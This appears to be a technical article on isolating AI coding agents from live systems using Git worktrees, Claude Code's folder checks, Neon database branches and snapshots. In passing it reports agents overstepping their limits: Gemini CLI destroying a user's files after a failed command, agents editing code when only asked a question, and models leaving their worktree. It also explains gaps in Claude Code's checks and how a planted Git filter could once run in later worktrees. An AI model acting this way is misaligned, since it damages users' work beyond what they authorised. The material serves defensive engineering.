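# Isolating AI agents from live systems with worktrees, database branches and snapshots

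## What a disposable copy of live state is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, edit files, query databases and call web services, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. An agent working on software that is already in use can change live state, which is the files, data and services that real users and other programs depend on. A disposable copy is a copy of some of that state that the agent may change freely and the agent's operator can delete without altering the original.

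Programmers made disposable copies of live state long before agents existed. Agents now commonly use several kinds: worktrees (extra working folders of one code repository), database branches, temporary running instances of an application, and sandboxes (isolated machines that can be restored to a saved state). A mistake inside a copy is easy to undo, because the operator can discard the copy and start again. But much of what an agent can affect lies outside any copy, and most of the hard problems arise there.

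### What one task touches

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add a loyalty tier (bronze, silver or gold) to the customer table, which has one row per customer in the shop's database. The agent edits source files so that the account and checkout pages show the tier. It may install or upgrade a software package. It starts processes, such as a test server, a database session and perhaps a background job that works out each customer's tier from past orders. It changes the database by adding a column for the tier and then filling it. It needs credentials for this work, such as the database password and the keys to the shop's payment and email accounts. Some of the code it runs calls outside services, so a test of the "welcome to gold" message may send an email to a real customer.

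A single action by an agent can have wider effects than people expect. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends one web request. The request triggers server-side business logic that launches background jobs, calls other companies' interfaces, writes files and alters the database.

Source files are the easiest of these things to copy. Installed packages are included too if the copy covers the machine's whole file system and not just the project folder. Running processes are harder because much of their state is in memory, so only a copy that includes memory preserves them. The database often runs on a different machine and then needs its own copy. Credentials are easy to copy, but a copied key still gives access to the real account. The shop cannot copy the payment company's records or the customer's inbox, which belong to other people, so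 it can only connect the agent to a test version or a stand-in.

The copies also have to be consistent with each other. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that is running a Python program connected to a database and trying out several table layouts. If it copies only the database, the program keeps using cached information about the old layout. If it copies only the program, every attempt writes to the same database, so changes from one attempt carry over into the next.

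### Environments, commits and four words for saved state

Software teams usually keep several running versions of an application. Production is the version that customers use, and its state is the live state. Staging is a version that the team builds to resemble production, so that it can test changes there first. The development environment is the programmer's own, often with invented data. Settings are often all that separates these environments, so a program in development that has production's address and password will make its changes in production.

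Most teams keep source code in Git, a program that records the history of a folder. A commit points to a snapshot of the files at one moment and records the author, a message and a link to the commit before it. A branch is a movable 41-byte pointer to a commit, so creating one is nearly instant however large the project is. A worktree gives a branch its own folder, so that two agents can edit one project without overwriting each other. Going back to an old commit restores the files that Git tracks, but it doesn't remove the shop's new database column.

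People use the words snapshot, checkpoint, backup and rollback loosely, but the differences matter once an agent can delete things. A snapshot is a stored image of a system's state at one moment. A checkpoint is a snapshot that a person or program takes during a task, for instance just before an agent alters the customer table, so that the system can be returned to that state. A backup is a separate copy that survives the loss of the original. Google Cloud's *Compare snapshots and backups* explains that snapshots use space within the storage instance, while backups are stored outside it. According to Huawei Cloud's *What Are the Differences Between Backups and Snapshots?*, deleting a disk also deletes its snapshots. An agent with permission to delete such a disk can therefore destroy both the data and its snapshots with one command.

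Rollback returns a system to an earlier snapshot or checkpoint. Google Cloud warns that it is destructive because it deletes the latest version of the data. If the shop takes a snapshot at ten o'clock and rolls its live database back at noon, it undoes the agent's mistake but also loses two hours of customers' orders.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reproduced this on a small scale. An agent edited a file, and another writer then changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the second writer's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the earlier version, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the other. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. The test covered only four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings, but the mechanism does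 not depend on the sample size, because a snapshot contains no changes made after it was taken. If only the agent uses a disposable copy, restoring that copy cannot erase anyone else's work.

### Copy-on-write

Full copies use a lot of storage and are slow to make. If the shop's database holds one terabyte, ten agents with a full copy each need ten more terabytes and must wait for the copying to finish. Copy-on-write avoids most of this storage and waiting. A new copy contains only references to the original's storage, so the agent reads the shared data. When the agent first changes a piece of data, the system writes the new version elsewhere and points the copy to it. The original still refers to the old piece, so its users see no change.

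PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, stores each table as a series of fixed-size pages, usually 8 kB each, according to PostgreSQL's *Database Page Layout*. At that size, a one-terabyte database has about 134 million pages. An agent that changes 10,000 of them adds about 80 MB of storage, less than 0.01% of the original. Ten such agents add about 0.8 GB, whereas ten full copies would add ten terabytes.

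This sum depends on how many pages change, not how many rows. Changing one word in a customer's record adds a whole page, and 10,000 such changes scattered over the table can add as much as completely rewriting 10,000 pages. Filling in the loyalty tier for every customer changes every page of the customer table.

A copy also takes up more space as the live database changes, even if nobody opens it, because the system has to keep the old pages the copy still refers to. The copy and the original share most of their storage, so damage to that storage harms both. A copy-on-write copy is therefore a poor backup, though it is a good place to experiment. Neon, a cloud version of PostgreSQL, applies copy-on-write to whole databases.

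### The recovery boundary

A rollback restores only what the snapshot contains. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the limit of what a checkpoint covers its "recovery boundary". In their model, an agent system has many parts that change separately, such as the conversation, the project files and the running tools, and a checkpoint records some of them. Remote services, mailboxes, payment systems and other people are outside the system.

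Write S(t) for the state inside the boundary at time t, and W(t) for the state of the world outside. Rolling back at time r to a checkpoint from time c leaves S(c) together with W(r). The inside is old and the outside is current. For the shop, with a checkpoint that covers the files and the agent's own copy of the database, it might go like this:

| Time | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
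|---|---|---|
| 10:00, checkpoint | No tier column; no record of any mailing | No customer has had a message |
| 10:20, the agent has worked | Tier column filled; 300 messages on record | 300 customers have had a message |
| 10:25, after the rollback | No tier column; no record of any mailing | 300 customers have had a message |

The last row describes a situation that had never existed before. At ten o'clock the records and the world agreed, and at twenty past they agreed again. After the rollback they do not, and an agent that resumes from the records will write to the same 300 people a second time. (Wu and colleagues went on to provoke failures of this family in working agent systems.)

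Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems and found three common scopes for a checkpoint. Some checkpoints hold only the agent framework's own state, which is the conversation and the progress of the task. Others hold the project's files. The widest hold an entire machine, including its memory and running programs, but nothing outside it. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that returns to an earlier state within milliseconds but does not undo changes on remote systems; handling a write to a remote database requires that database's cooperation, a delay before the write is sent, or a second action to offset it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. If the sandbox is then rolled back, the report no longer matches the database.

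An operator can extend the boundary of the disposable copy. For example, giving the agent its own database branch brings the shop's customer table inside the boundary, but the shop has no way to include the customer's inbox.

### An edited file, a charged card, a sent email

Rollback is one of three ways to deal with an unwanted action. The other two are prevention, which stops the action before it takes effect, and compensation, which offsets the action with a new one but does not erase it.

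Rollback is usually enough for an edited source file. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever restores it must already have the right to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen the changed version or acted on it. A private file with a checkpoint meets all three, but without the checkpoint it fails the first. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes how Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, tried to move a user's files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and the move commands destroyed the files one after another. The agent could not revert the operation when the user asked it to.

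Restoring the shop's order table does not reverse a card charge, and it can make things worse by removing the order while the charge remains. The shop has to compensate with a refund, which normally appears on the customer's statement as a separate credit beside the original charge, although a refund soon after the charge may make the charge drop off, as Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains. The shop can also avoid the need for a refund by having the bank authorise a payment first and capturing the money later. Stripe notes that until the capture, the shop can cancel the payment and has nothing to refund.

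Only prevention fully works for email because, as Vanlightly observes, nobody can make a message unread once the wrong recipient has read it. The shop can send a correction, but that does little to make up for disclosing another customer's purchases. Its main protection is to hold outgoing mail in a queue until a person or a check releases it.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They classed 333 as having no effect on outside state. Of the other 203, they classed 31 as having effects that can be exactly restored, 18 as having effects that can be compensated for, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. These are draft judgements made with AI help, and they seem to overstate how many tools' effects can be rolled back. When Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools classed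 as restorable, only two tools in the whole sample ended up with that rating.

Rollback can also leave the cause of an error in place, wherever the boundary is drawn. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored system would have followed again.

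### Why agents made these tools common

None of this technology is new, but agents have made people need it more often, partly because an agent can attempt a task many times. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes agents that pursue several solutions in parallel and keep only the one that succeeds. Each attempt needs files and data that the others cannot change, and nearly all of these copies are later deleted. Extra attempts improved results in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), where success rates in a test of database questions rose by 14 to 70 per cent as models made more requests.

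Agents also often make mistakes that need to be undone. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found that in about a tenth of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds, the agent had done more than the developer asked. Some agents took a question about the code as permission to change it. Developers fixed the problem themselves more often in these episodes than in any other kind, probably because undoing the extra changes is easier than telling the agent what to undo.

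Fewer people now watch each step an agent takes. In February 2026, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that experienced users tend to turn on automatic approval, and that the longest sessions ran for more than forty minutes without a person stepping in. Anthropic saw the longest stretches shorten somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

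Liu and colleagues observed that agents on Neon created 20 times more database branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks. They don't give the underlying counts, but if both ratios have the same basis, agents rolled back about two and a half times as often per branch as people. A later report, Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), attributes 97 per cent of the branches created on Neon in October 2025 to agents, up from 0.1 per cent two years before. Databricks owns Neon and sells database branching, so it has an interest in the trend, but its figure is consistent with the 20-to-1 ratio, which would put the agents' share near 95 per cent.

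The 50-fold figure is not a rate of mistakes, because a count of rollbacks does not distinguish botched changes from discarded experiments. An agent that tries ten table layouts and keeps the best one may discard nine without having done anything wrong.

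## Git worktrees in Claude Code

A worktree is the simplest kind of disposable copy and covers only a project's files. Git has had worktrees since 2015, but few programmers used them until coding agents made it common to run several sessions on one project at once, according to GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* GitHub's Copilot app now starts each session in a new worktree by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal and desktop, creates worktrees on request and adds checks to keep each session inside its own.

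### What Git creates and what it shares

A project's original folder, the main checkout, contains the project's files and a hidden `.git` directory, which holds the history. The command `git worktree add ../loyalty` makes a second folder, writes every tracked file into it in full and starts a new branch named loyalty. The two folders share only the history, so this isn't copy-on-write.

In the second folder, .git is a small text file rather than a directory. It gives the path of a private subdirectory inside the main checkout's .git directory. According to the Git manual, this subdirectory holds what has to differ between worktrees. The most important items are HEAD, which points to the branch in use, and the index, which lists the file versions that will go into the next commit. An agent can therefore prepare a commit in its own folder without disturbing one that a programmer has half prepared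 in the main checkout.

Worktrees share nearly everything else. Git reads stored file contents, commits, branches, tags, configuration and hooks (scripts that run automatically at moments such as a commit) from the main .git directory. That directory also holds the stash, where programmers set aside unfinished changes.

When an agent commits in its worktree, the commit goes into the common store. The programmer can see it immediately from the main checkout, and it outlasts the worktree's folder as long as a branch points to it. But through the same store, the agent can also do damage that deleting the worktree won't undo. It can delete a branch that no worktree is using, discard someone's stash, or change a hook that then runs at the programmer's next commit.

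Git normally allows only one worktree to use a given branch at a time. The *Codex Manual*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, explains that commits could be lost if two folders moved the branch's pointer independently.

### One session from start to finish

If the owner of the online shop starts the loyalty-tier task with `claude --worktree loyalty-tier`, Claude Code creates the folder `.claude/worktrees/loyalty-tier` inside the project, on a new branch named `worktree-loyalty-tier`, according to Anthropic's documentation.

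By default, the new branch starts from the main branch on the remote, which is the team's shared copy of the repository on a server. If nobody has fetched from the remote in the last 24 hours, Claude Code first tries to get the latest version. If that takes more than five seconds, it uses the version it already has. Commits that a programmer has not yet pushed will be missing from the worktree. A setting makes new worktrees start from the programmer's current local commit instead, which is useful when agents have to build on unfinished work.

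The agent then installs the project's packages, edits the account and checkout pages, runs the tests and commits the result. It can push the branch and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch that other people can review. If the session stops partway, Claude Code can resume it in the same worktree. (Reversing single edits during a session is a job for its separate file checkpoints.)

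On exit, Claude Code checks for work that deleting the worktree would destroy, such as changed files, new files and new commits. If there is none and the user never named the session, it deletes the folder and the branch. The loyalty-tier session contains commits, so Claude Code asks whether to keep the worktree or remove it. Removing it deletes the folder, the branch and all the work in them. The user can easily discard a failed attempt this way, but can also lose a good one by answering carelessly if the agent never pushed it.

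Claude Code can also give a separate worktree to each subagent, a helper that a session starts for part of its task. It removes a subagent's worktree when the subagent finishes without making any changes. While an agent is running, Claude Code locks its worktree so that no other cleanup process can delete it.

### Four checks and what they miss

An agent in a worktree runs on the same machine as the main checkout, usually with the same rights to change files. Git does nothing to keep it in its own folder. Claude Code adds four checks:

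1. It blocks its own editing tools from changing a file in the main checkout.
2. It blocks a shell command that would run in the main checkout, or whose working directory it can't confirm is elsewhere.
3. It blocks a command that points Git back at the main checkout, for example through the option `git -C`.
4. It blocks a command if it can't tell from the text that any Git command inside will stay in the worktree. This happens, for instance, when a script works out the command's name only as it runs. Users can't turn this check off.

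Two of the four checks concern Git because an ordinary Git command can do a lot of harm in the wrong folder. For example, `git reset --hard` discards every uncommitted change to tracked files. For PowerShell commands, Claude Code applies only the working-directory check.

The four checks are good at catching an agent that has lost track of which folder it is in. Their main limit, as Anthropic states, is that none of them tracks which files a shell command writes. If an agent in the loyalty-tier worktree ran `cp checkout.py ../../../checkout.py`, it would overwrite the programmer's own copy of the checkout page, and none of the checks would stop it. A test script that writes to a fixed path could do the same by accident. Whether such a command runs depends on Claude Code's general permission rules and on its sandbox, if the user has turned that on.

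Agents sometimes lose track of which folder they should work in. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, introduced worktrees with an enforced boundary in October 2025, but later replaced most of that code with about 200 lines of instructions telling the model to stay in its folder. AI Engineer's *Replacing Cursor’s worktree machinery with Markdown* (2026) reports a talk in which David Gomes of Cursor said that, over long sessions, models could forget the instruction and start changing the main checkout. In simple tests Haiku, a small Anthropic model, did this very often, while Cursor's Composer and xAI's Grok did much better, though Gomes gave no figures. Cursor planned a partial return to built-in worktrees. Cursor's *Worktrees* now describes them in its agent-centred window, while the ordinary editor still uses the instructions.

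Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, measured what separate folders add to instructions. A manager agent divided each task among several "engineer" agents. In one version every engineer had its own worktree. In the other they all worked in one folder, and the manager assigned them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. The tasks came from PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, and Commit0-Lite, where they write Python libraries from a skeleton. The scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

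| Test | One agent alone | Several agents, one folder | Several agents, own worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

On PaperBench, the agents sharing one folder did worse than a single agent. Instructions worked better on Commit0-Lite, probably because the skeleton shows in advance which files depend on which. The model dates from 2025, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but with separate folders, ordinary edits don't have to rely on that.

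### Approvals that outlive the worktree

Claude Code deliberately carries some things over from the main checkout. Plugins installed for the project also load in its worktrees. Custom skills and commands that Git doesn't track load there too, unless the worktree has its own.

Saved permissions matter more. When a user answers a request to run a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves the rule in the main checkout's settings. The rule applies in the main checkout and every other worktree of the project, even after the worktree where it was approved is gone. On Windows, and in a few other cases, the rule stays with the worktree. Suppose the shop's owner approves the command that alters the database because the agent is working in a disposable copy. A month later, a session in the main checkout can run the same command without asking, and the settings there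 may point to a different database.

The shared .git directory carries a similar risk. Git's configuration can define a filter, which is a shell command that Git runs when it writes out certain files. Claude Code used to run a repository's own filters whenever it created a worktree, so an agent in one worktree could in principle have planted a command that ran when the next one was created. Claude Code now skips these filters because, as Anthropic notes, anything that can write to the repository, including Claude, could have added one.

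A full clone avoids this problem. It has its own branches, configuration, hooks and stash, so an ordinary Git mistake in the clone doesn't affect the programmer's local branches. Before worktrees became popular, some programmers kept several clones for parallel work. But a clone usually needs its own copy of the history, and programmers have to push and fetch commits to move them between clones. A clone on the same laptop also shares the original's disk, databases and network ports. For cloud tasks, Codex provides more complete separation by cloning the repository into an isolated environment.

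### What worktrees cost

A fresh worktree has no installed packages or saved build results, because Git doesn't track them. The programming blog Emacs Redux calls this the main downside for large Java and JavaScript projects. Worktrees also use disk space. Git stores the history only once, but if a project has 200 MB of tracked files and 1 GB of packages, ten worktrees with ordinary full installations add 12 GB.

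Unused worktrees pile up too. Gomes said that some Cursor users ran hundreds of them and filled their disks. The products clean up in different ways:

- Codex keeps the 15 most recent worktrees that it manages, with some exceptions, and saves a snapshot of the work before it deletes an older one.
- Cursor keeps up to 25 per machine. Its cleanup can also delete worktrees that a programmer made by hand with Git.
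- Claude Code periodically removes old worktrees that it made for subagents and background sessions, but keeps any with changed files or unpushed commits. It never removes hand-made ones in this way. Runs that a script starts without a person present leave their worktrees behind, and someone has to delete them.

Claude Code's approach is the least likely to destroy work and the most likely to leave clutter.

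Merging is a larger drawback, and how large depends on the task. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), four agents in parallel worktrees finished 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as they would have one at a time, as estimated from the sum of their running times. They were searching for better algorithms, so separate attempts could compete and most could be discarded rather than merged.

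Geng and Neubig's agents, which had to combine their work into one product, got better results than a single agent but were slower and more expensive. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the group in worktrees took 15 per cent longer than a single agent on PaperBench and more than twice as long on Commit0-Lite. Model costs roughly doubled on PaperBench and quadrupled on Commit0-Lite. The engineer agents worked at the same time, but the manager agent merged their branches one after another. Going from four engineers to eight lowered the score on Commit0-Lite, partly because more engineers were changing closely related code.

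A merge that succeeds can still produce a broken program. Git reports a conflict when two branches change the same part of a file. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) makes the general point that separate workspaces do not track how changes depend on each other.

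People then have to review the result. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites a report on more than 10,000 developers in which AI adoption was correlated with 98 per cent more merged pull requests and a 91 per cent increase in review time. The report covers AI tools of every kind, but running more agents in parallel also adds to the work waiting for review.

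### The missing .env file

Many projects keep their settings and passwords in a file named .env. Teams usually tell Git to ignore this file so that the passwords don't end up in the project's history. A new worktree contains only tracked files, so it has no .env, and programs that need it fail.

In the OpenAI forum post *Codex worktrees need a runtime preflight for missing .env files*, a Codex user reported that 160 of 163 tests passed in a new worktree. The other three failed before reaching the code they were supposed to test, because a web address was missing from the settings. An agent could easily mistake failures like these for a fault in its own change.

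Claude Code solves this with a file named .worktreeinclude in the project's main folder, which lists file names or patterns in the same format as .gitignore. When Claude Code creates a worktree, it copies in every Git-ignored file that matches the list. The shop needs only one line, `.env`. Codex and PostHog's coding agent support the same kind of file, and PostHog's agent also has a .worktreelink file for items too large to copy. Linking is riskier than copying because a change made through a link alters the original. Cursor advises against linking installed packages because doing so could cause problems in the main checkout.

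Even with a true copy of .env, the worktree's program uses the same database and port as before, and it connects to production if the passwords are for production. The forum user supplied three dummy values instead of copying any secrets, and suggested keeping a tracked file of harmless test settings.

### Two agents and one database

Shared settings can cause trouble even when production is not involved. Suppose the shop's programmer runs two agents on one laptop. Agent A adds the loyalty tier, and Agent B adds each customer's country for tax purposes. Each has its own worktree and a copy of the same .env file, which names a local test database and port 3000. (A port is a numbered address at which a program receives connections, and normally only one program can use it at a time.) Each agent writes a migration, a script that changes the database's tables. Events might then go like this:

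1. Agent A runs its migration, which adds a tier column with "bronze" as the default. It starts its test server on port 3000.
2. Agent B runs its migration. This adds a country column, fills it in for existing customers and makes it compulsory for new ones.
3. Agent B tries to start its own server, which fails because Agent A's server is using the port. Agent B's test script only waits until something answers on port 3000, so it carries on.
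4. Agent A tests the sign-up page. Its code doesn't supply a country, so the database rejects the new customer and the test fails.
5. Agent B has broken the checkout page with a typing error. It tests the page, but the request goes to Agent A's server, which has a working copy. The test passes.

Agent A's correct code has now failed its test, while Agent B's broken code has passed. Agent A may then try to fix sign-up code that was already correct. Neither agent has touched the other's files, and if they edited different files, Git will merge both branches without reporting a conflict. Deleting both worktrees won't remove the two new columns from the database.

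*Extending Claude Code's native worktree support* (Galarza, 2026) describes the database half of this problem for parallel agents working on a web application. Claude Code lets users replace its default method of creating worktrees with their own script. Galarza's script creates the worktree, copies in the ignored files, writes a settings file with database names based on the branch name, and then runs the project's setup. A second script deletes those databases when Claude Code removes the worktree. The same method would work for ports if the script also gave each worktree its own port number.

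Galarza adds that an OpenAI team made its whole application start separately in each worktree, so that each copy has its own logs and performance data. OpenAI's Codex app has a simpler solution for projects that can run only one instance at a time. The user moves a task from its worktree to the main checkout and tests it there, which avoids collisions but rules out parallel testing.

Separate databases stop the agents from spoiling each other's tests, but a database built by a setup script contains only the data the script loads. The shop's real customer table may have missing country values, duplicate accounts and millions of rows, so a migration that works on twenty invented customers can still fail on the real table or lock it for an hour.

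## Neon's copy-on-write database branches

A database branch gives an agent a copy of the shop's real customer table, including its missing countries and duplicate accounts, that the agent can damage without affecting the original. Neon can branch a very large database as quickly as a small one because it stores the database's history as well as its latest state.

### Separating the database program from its storage

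An ordinary PostgreSQL server runs queries and manages the data files on its own disk. Neon splits these two jobs between different machines. According to Neon's *The lakebase architecture*, a "compute" is a standard PostgreSQL process that runs queries using its memory and a local cache. If the process dies, Neon can replace everything it held. A separate storage layer keeps the data.

The write-ahead log connects the two. PostgreSQL writes a record of every change to this log, so that it can recover after a crash. An ordinary server deletes or reuses old parts of the log once its data files are up to date. Neon treats the log as the main record of the database. When a customer places an order, this happens:

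1. The compute changes the affected pages in its memory and produces log records that describe the changes.
2. It sends those records to three servers called safekeepers.
3. Once a majority of the safekeepers have confirmed that they hold the records, the shop learns that the order is saved.
4. Later, another server, the pageserver, sorts the records and writes them into files. It uploads these to cloud storage and never alters them.

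Every log record has a log sequence number (LSN), and these numbers only increase, so each LSN identifies one moment in the database's history. Neon can return to any moment within a set window, which is six hours on its free plan and up to 30 days on its most expensive one.

### Marking a place in the log

To create a branch, Neon records the parent branch and the log sequence number (LSN) where the new branch starts. Linnakangas (2023) explains in *Deep dive into Neon storage engine* that the branch is empty at first. Neon stores the branch's later log records separately from the parent's and reads unchanged data from the parent.

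The pageserver doesn't keep a finished copy of every page at every moment. It keeps occasional complete images of a page, together with the log records that came after them, and rebuilds the page when a compute needs it. Suppose Neon branches the shop's database at LSN 500, and one page of the customer table has this history:

| LSN | Log | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | Parent | Neon stores a complete image of the page |
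| 460 | Parent | A customer changes her address |
| 490 | Parent | A new customer signs up |
| 510 | Branch | The agent sets a customer's tier to gold |
| 530 | Parent | A customer changes his phone number |

The agent first reads the page before changing anything. Its compute checks memory and then its local cache, finds the page in neither, and requests it from the pageserver. The pageserver takes the image from 420, applies records 460 and 490, and returns the result. After the agent's change, the branch's version of the page consists of the same image with records 460, 490 and 510. The live version has 460, 490 and 530, so the shop's customers never see the gold tier and the new phone number stays out of the agent's branch.

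The compute caches the page, so the next read is fast. The first read is slower because it crosses the network and may require replaying a long series of records. Neon keeps these series short by writing new page images in the background, but it can't delete old records that a branch still needs.

### A compute for every live branch

A branch is only a record in the storage layer until a compute starts. Neon's *Manage computes* explains that a program can connect to a branch only through a compute that belongs to that branch. Two branches can't share a compute because Neon runs standard PostgreSQL, whose server works with one current version of each page and appends to one log.

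Creating a branch takes milliseconds whatever the size of the database, according to Neon's *Higher manual snapshot limit on paid plans*. The agent must also wait for the branch's new compute to start. Because this compute is separate, a heavy query on the branch doesn't take memory or processor time from the live database. By default, Neon suspends a compute after five minutes without activity and restarts it within a few hundred milliseconds when a program connects again. A project can therefore have hundreds of branches while only a few of them have a running compute.

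The compute is also most of the cost. On its cheaper paid plan, Neon charges $0.106 an hour for a compute with 4 GB of memory, $0.35 a month for each gigabyte of storage, and $1.50 a month for each branch beyond the first ten. Running an extra branch with 8 GB of memory for an hour costs about 21 cents, of which the branch itself accounts for a fifth of a cent. If an agent changed 10,000 pages, or about 80 MB, storing them for a month would cost about three cents.

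PostgresAI, a competitor, criticizes Neon on this point. Its product DBLab runs all its database copies on one shared machine. In *DBLab 4.0*, Tsechoev estimates that ten developers working with a one-terabyte database would cost about $800 a month on DBLab and about $8,570 on Amazon's Aurora, which, like Neon, gives each copy its own compute. But the estimate assumes that all ten Aurora computes run all month. Neon suspends idle computes, so occasional work costs much less than the comparison suggests. Ten agents on one shared machine would also slow each other down if they all ran large migrations at once.

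### Snapshots that keep code and data together

Platforms such as Replit and v0 build applications from users' descriptions and create a database for each application. Neon (2025) introduced an Agent Plan for these platforms, with higher limits than its ordinary plans. The platforms' users often want to go back to an earlier version of an application. If the platform restores only the code, the old code may fail because columns in the database have since been added, removed or renamed.

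Neon's *Build versioning / checkpoints for your agent* describes how a platform can restore both code and database. After each change the agent makes, the platform takes a snapshot of the database and stores the snapshot's ID with the matching version of the code. When the user picks an older version, the platform looks up the ID and restores the snapshot. It can keep this list of versions in a separate database so that a restore doesn't erase the records of later versions.

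A branch for each version would be less convenient. Every new branch has its own connection string, the address and login details that an application uses to reach its database, so the application would need new settings after each rollback. Neon also won't delete a branch while other branches descend from it. According to Neon's *Database versioning with snapshots*, restoring a snapshot avoids both problems. Neon does it in four steps:

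1. It creates a new branch from the snapshot.
2. It moves the compute, along with its connection string, from the current production branch to the new one.
3. It copies the production branch's name and settings to the new branch.
4. It adds "(old)" to the name of the previous production branch and keeps it.

The application loses its connections during a restore, usually for a few milliseconds. The platform has to wait until Neon reports that the restore has finished, because a program that connects before then may reach the old data.

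The fourth step makes this kind of rollback less destructive than most. Orders that came in after the snapshot disappear from the live database but remain in the "(old)" branch, and a programmer can copy them back from there. Neon recommends deleting that branch after checking the restore, because it costs money to keep. For a shop with real customers, deleting the branch is more dangerous than the restore, and an agent cleaning up on its own could delete it too soon.

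A platform can also restore a snapshot to a temporary branch, so a user can look at an old version without changing the current one. Neon takes snapshots only of root branches, which have no parent. Paid plans now allow 100 manual snapshots per project, up from 10. A platform that takes one after every request will still reach the limit with a busy user, and then has to delete older versions.

### Why a long transaction is a poor substitute

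Long before databases had branches, programs could try out changes in a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. A program can also set a savepoint inside a transaction and later undo everything it has done since that point. An agent could open a transaction, add the tier column, run its tests and then undo all of it.

*BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of database branching, uses a loyalty tier to illustrate what agents need instead. In the example, an agent creates a branch, B1, and adds the tier column there. It then creates B2 from B1 and works out each customer's tier, but its thresholds are poor and nearly everyone lands in the lowest one. The agent goes back to B1, creates B3 and tries other thresholds. This time the tests pass, so it merges B3 and deletes the other branches.

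With savepoints, the agent could make the same attempts one after the other, but it would have to roll back the first before starting the second. It therefore couldn't compare the results side by side or give each attempt to a different agent. If its connection dropped, it would lose all its uncommitted changes. Other connections also can't see the changes in an open transaction, so a test server with its own connection wouldn't find the tier column.

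An open transaction can also disrupt the live database. In PostgreSQL, adding a column locks the table until the transaction ends. If the agent spent twenty minutes on its tests, the shop couldn't read its customer table during that time. PostgreSQL also keeps old versions of rows that an open transaction might still need, so the database grows.

Transactions work well for an agent that discards each attempt before starting the next. Ang and colleagues found that starting a new attempt took less time with transactions than with any other method they tested.

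### Disk blocks and hash trees

Neon's rivals share data between branches at other levels of the system:

| Design | Systems | What a new branch consists of | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | Neon | A parent and a position in its log | A compute has to start, and first reads may be slow |
| Shared disk blocks | Xata, Tiger Data, PostgreSQL 18 clones | A second index to the same blocks | A small change can copy a large block |
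| Content-addressed tree | Dolt | A pointer to the top of a tree | Large reads become slow |

Block-level systems work underneath the database program and don't track tables or rows. They share storage in blocks of 4 to 64 kB. On a system with 64 kB blocks, changing one customer's tier can copy as much data as eight PostgreSQL pages. Xata and Tiger Data spread the blocks over a cluster of storage servers, and each new branch needs a new database process, as on Neon.

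PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database if the file system supports copy-on-write, as XFS and Btrfs do, but only within the same PostgreSQL installation. No program can stay connected to the original while PostgreSQL makes the clone, so this method suits a test database much better than a live shop's.

Dolt stores tables in small chunks and identifies each chunk by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. The chunks form a tree in which every node lists the hashes of the nodes below it. When an agent changes a row, Dolt writes a new chunk and new nodes above it, and reuses the rest of the original tree. Git stores files in much the same way. Like Git, Dolt has built-in commands for comparing and merging branches, which Neon lacks. A new branch doesn't need a new process, but each query has to go down through the tree to reach the data.

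### How BranchBench tested the designs

Ang and colleagues, all at Columbia University, published BranchBench in April 2026. Each step of the benchmark is a loop with four parts. The test program creates a branch and connects to it, changes the data or the table layout, runs queries to evaluate the result, and then deletes the branch with a set probability. The program does this for five workloads, each with a limit of two hours:

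- In software development, five workers add features. Each step changes the table layout once and the data once.
- In failure reproduction, one worker looks for the past transaction that caused an error. It replays half of the transactions, checks for the error, and keeps halving the range. About ten branches are enough to search 1,000 transactions.
- In data cleaning, ten workers try out different repairs for missing or suspicious values.
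- In Monte Carlo tree search, ten workers build a tree of possible decisions, such as which warehouse should send each order, and spend most of their effort on the promising parts.
- In simulation, 1,000 workers each run one random trial of the future, with 50 changes to the data.

The full version of the test gave these results for the two systems that managed the most:

| Workload | Steps | Finished by Neon | Finished by Dolt |
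|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

No system completed all five. Tiger Data completed only failure reproduction. Xata completed none, but its team switched off the researchers' access during the tests, so the result is weak evidence about its design. PostgreSQL's own clones and transactions completed failure reproduction and simulation, where the program deletes every branch right after evaluating it.

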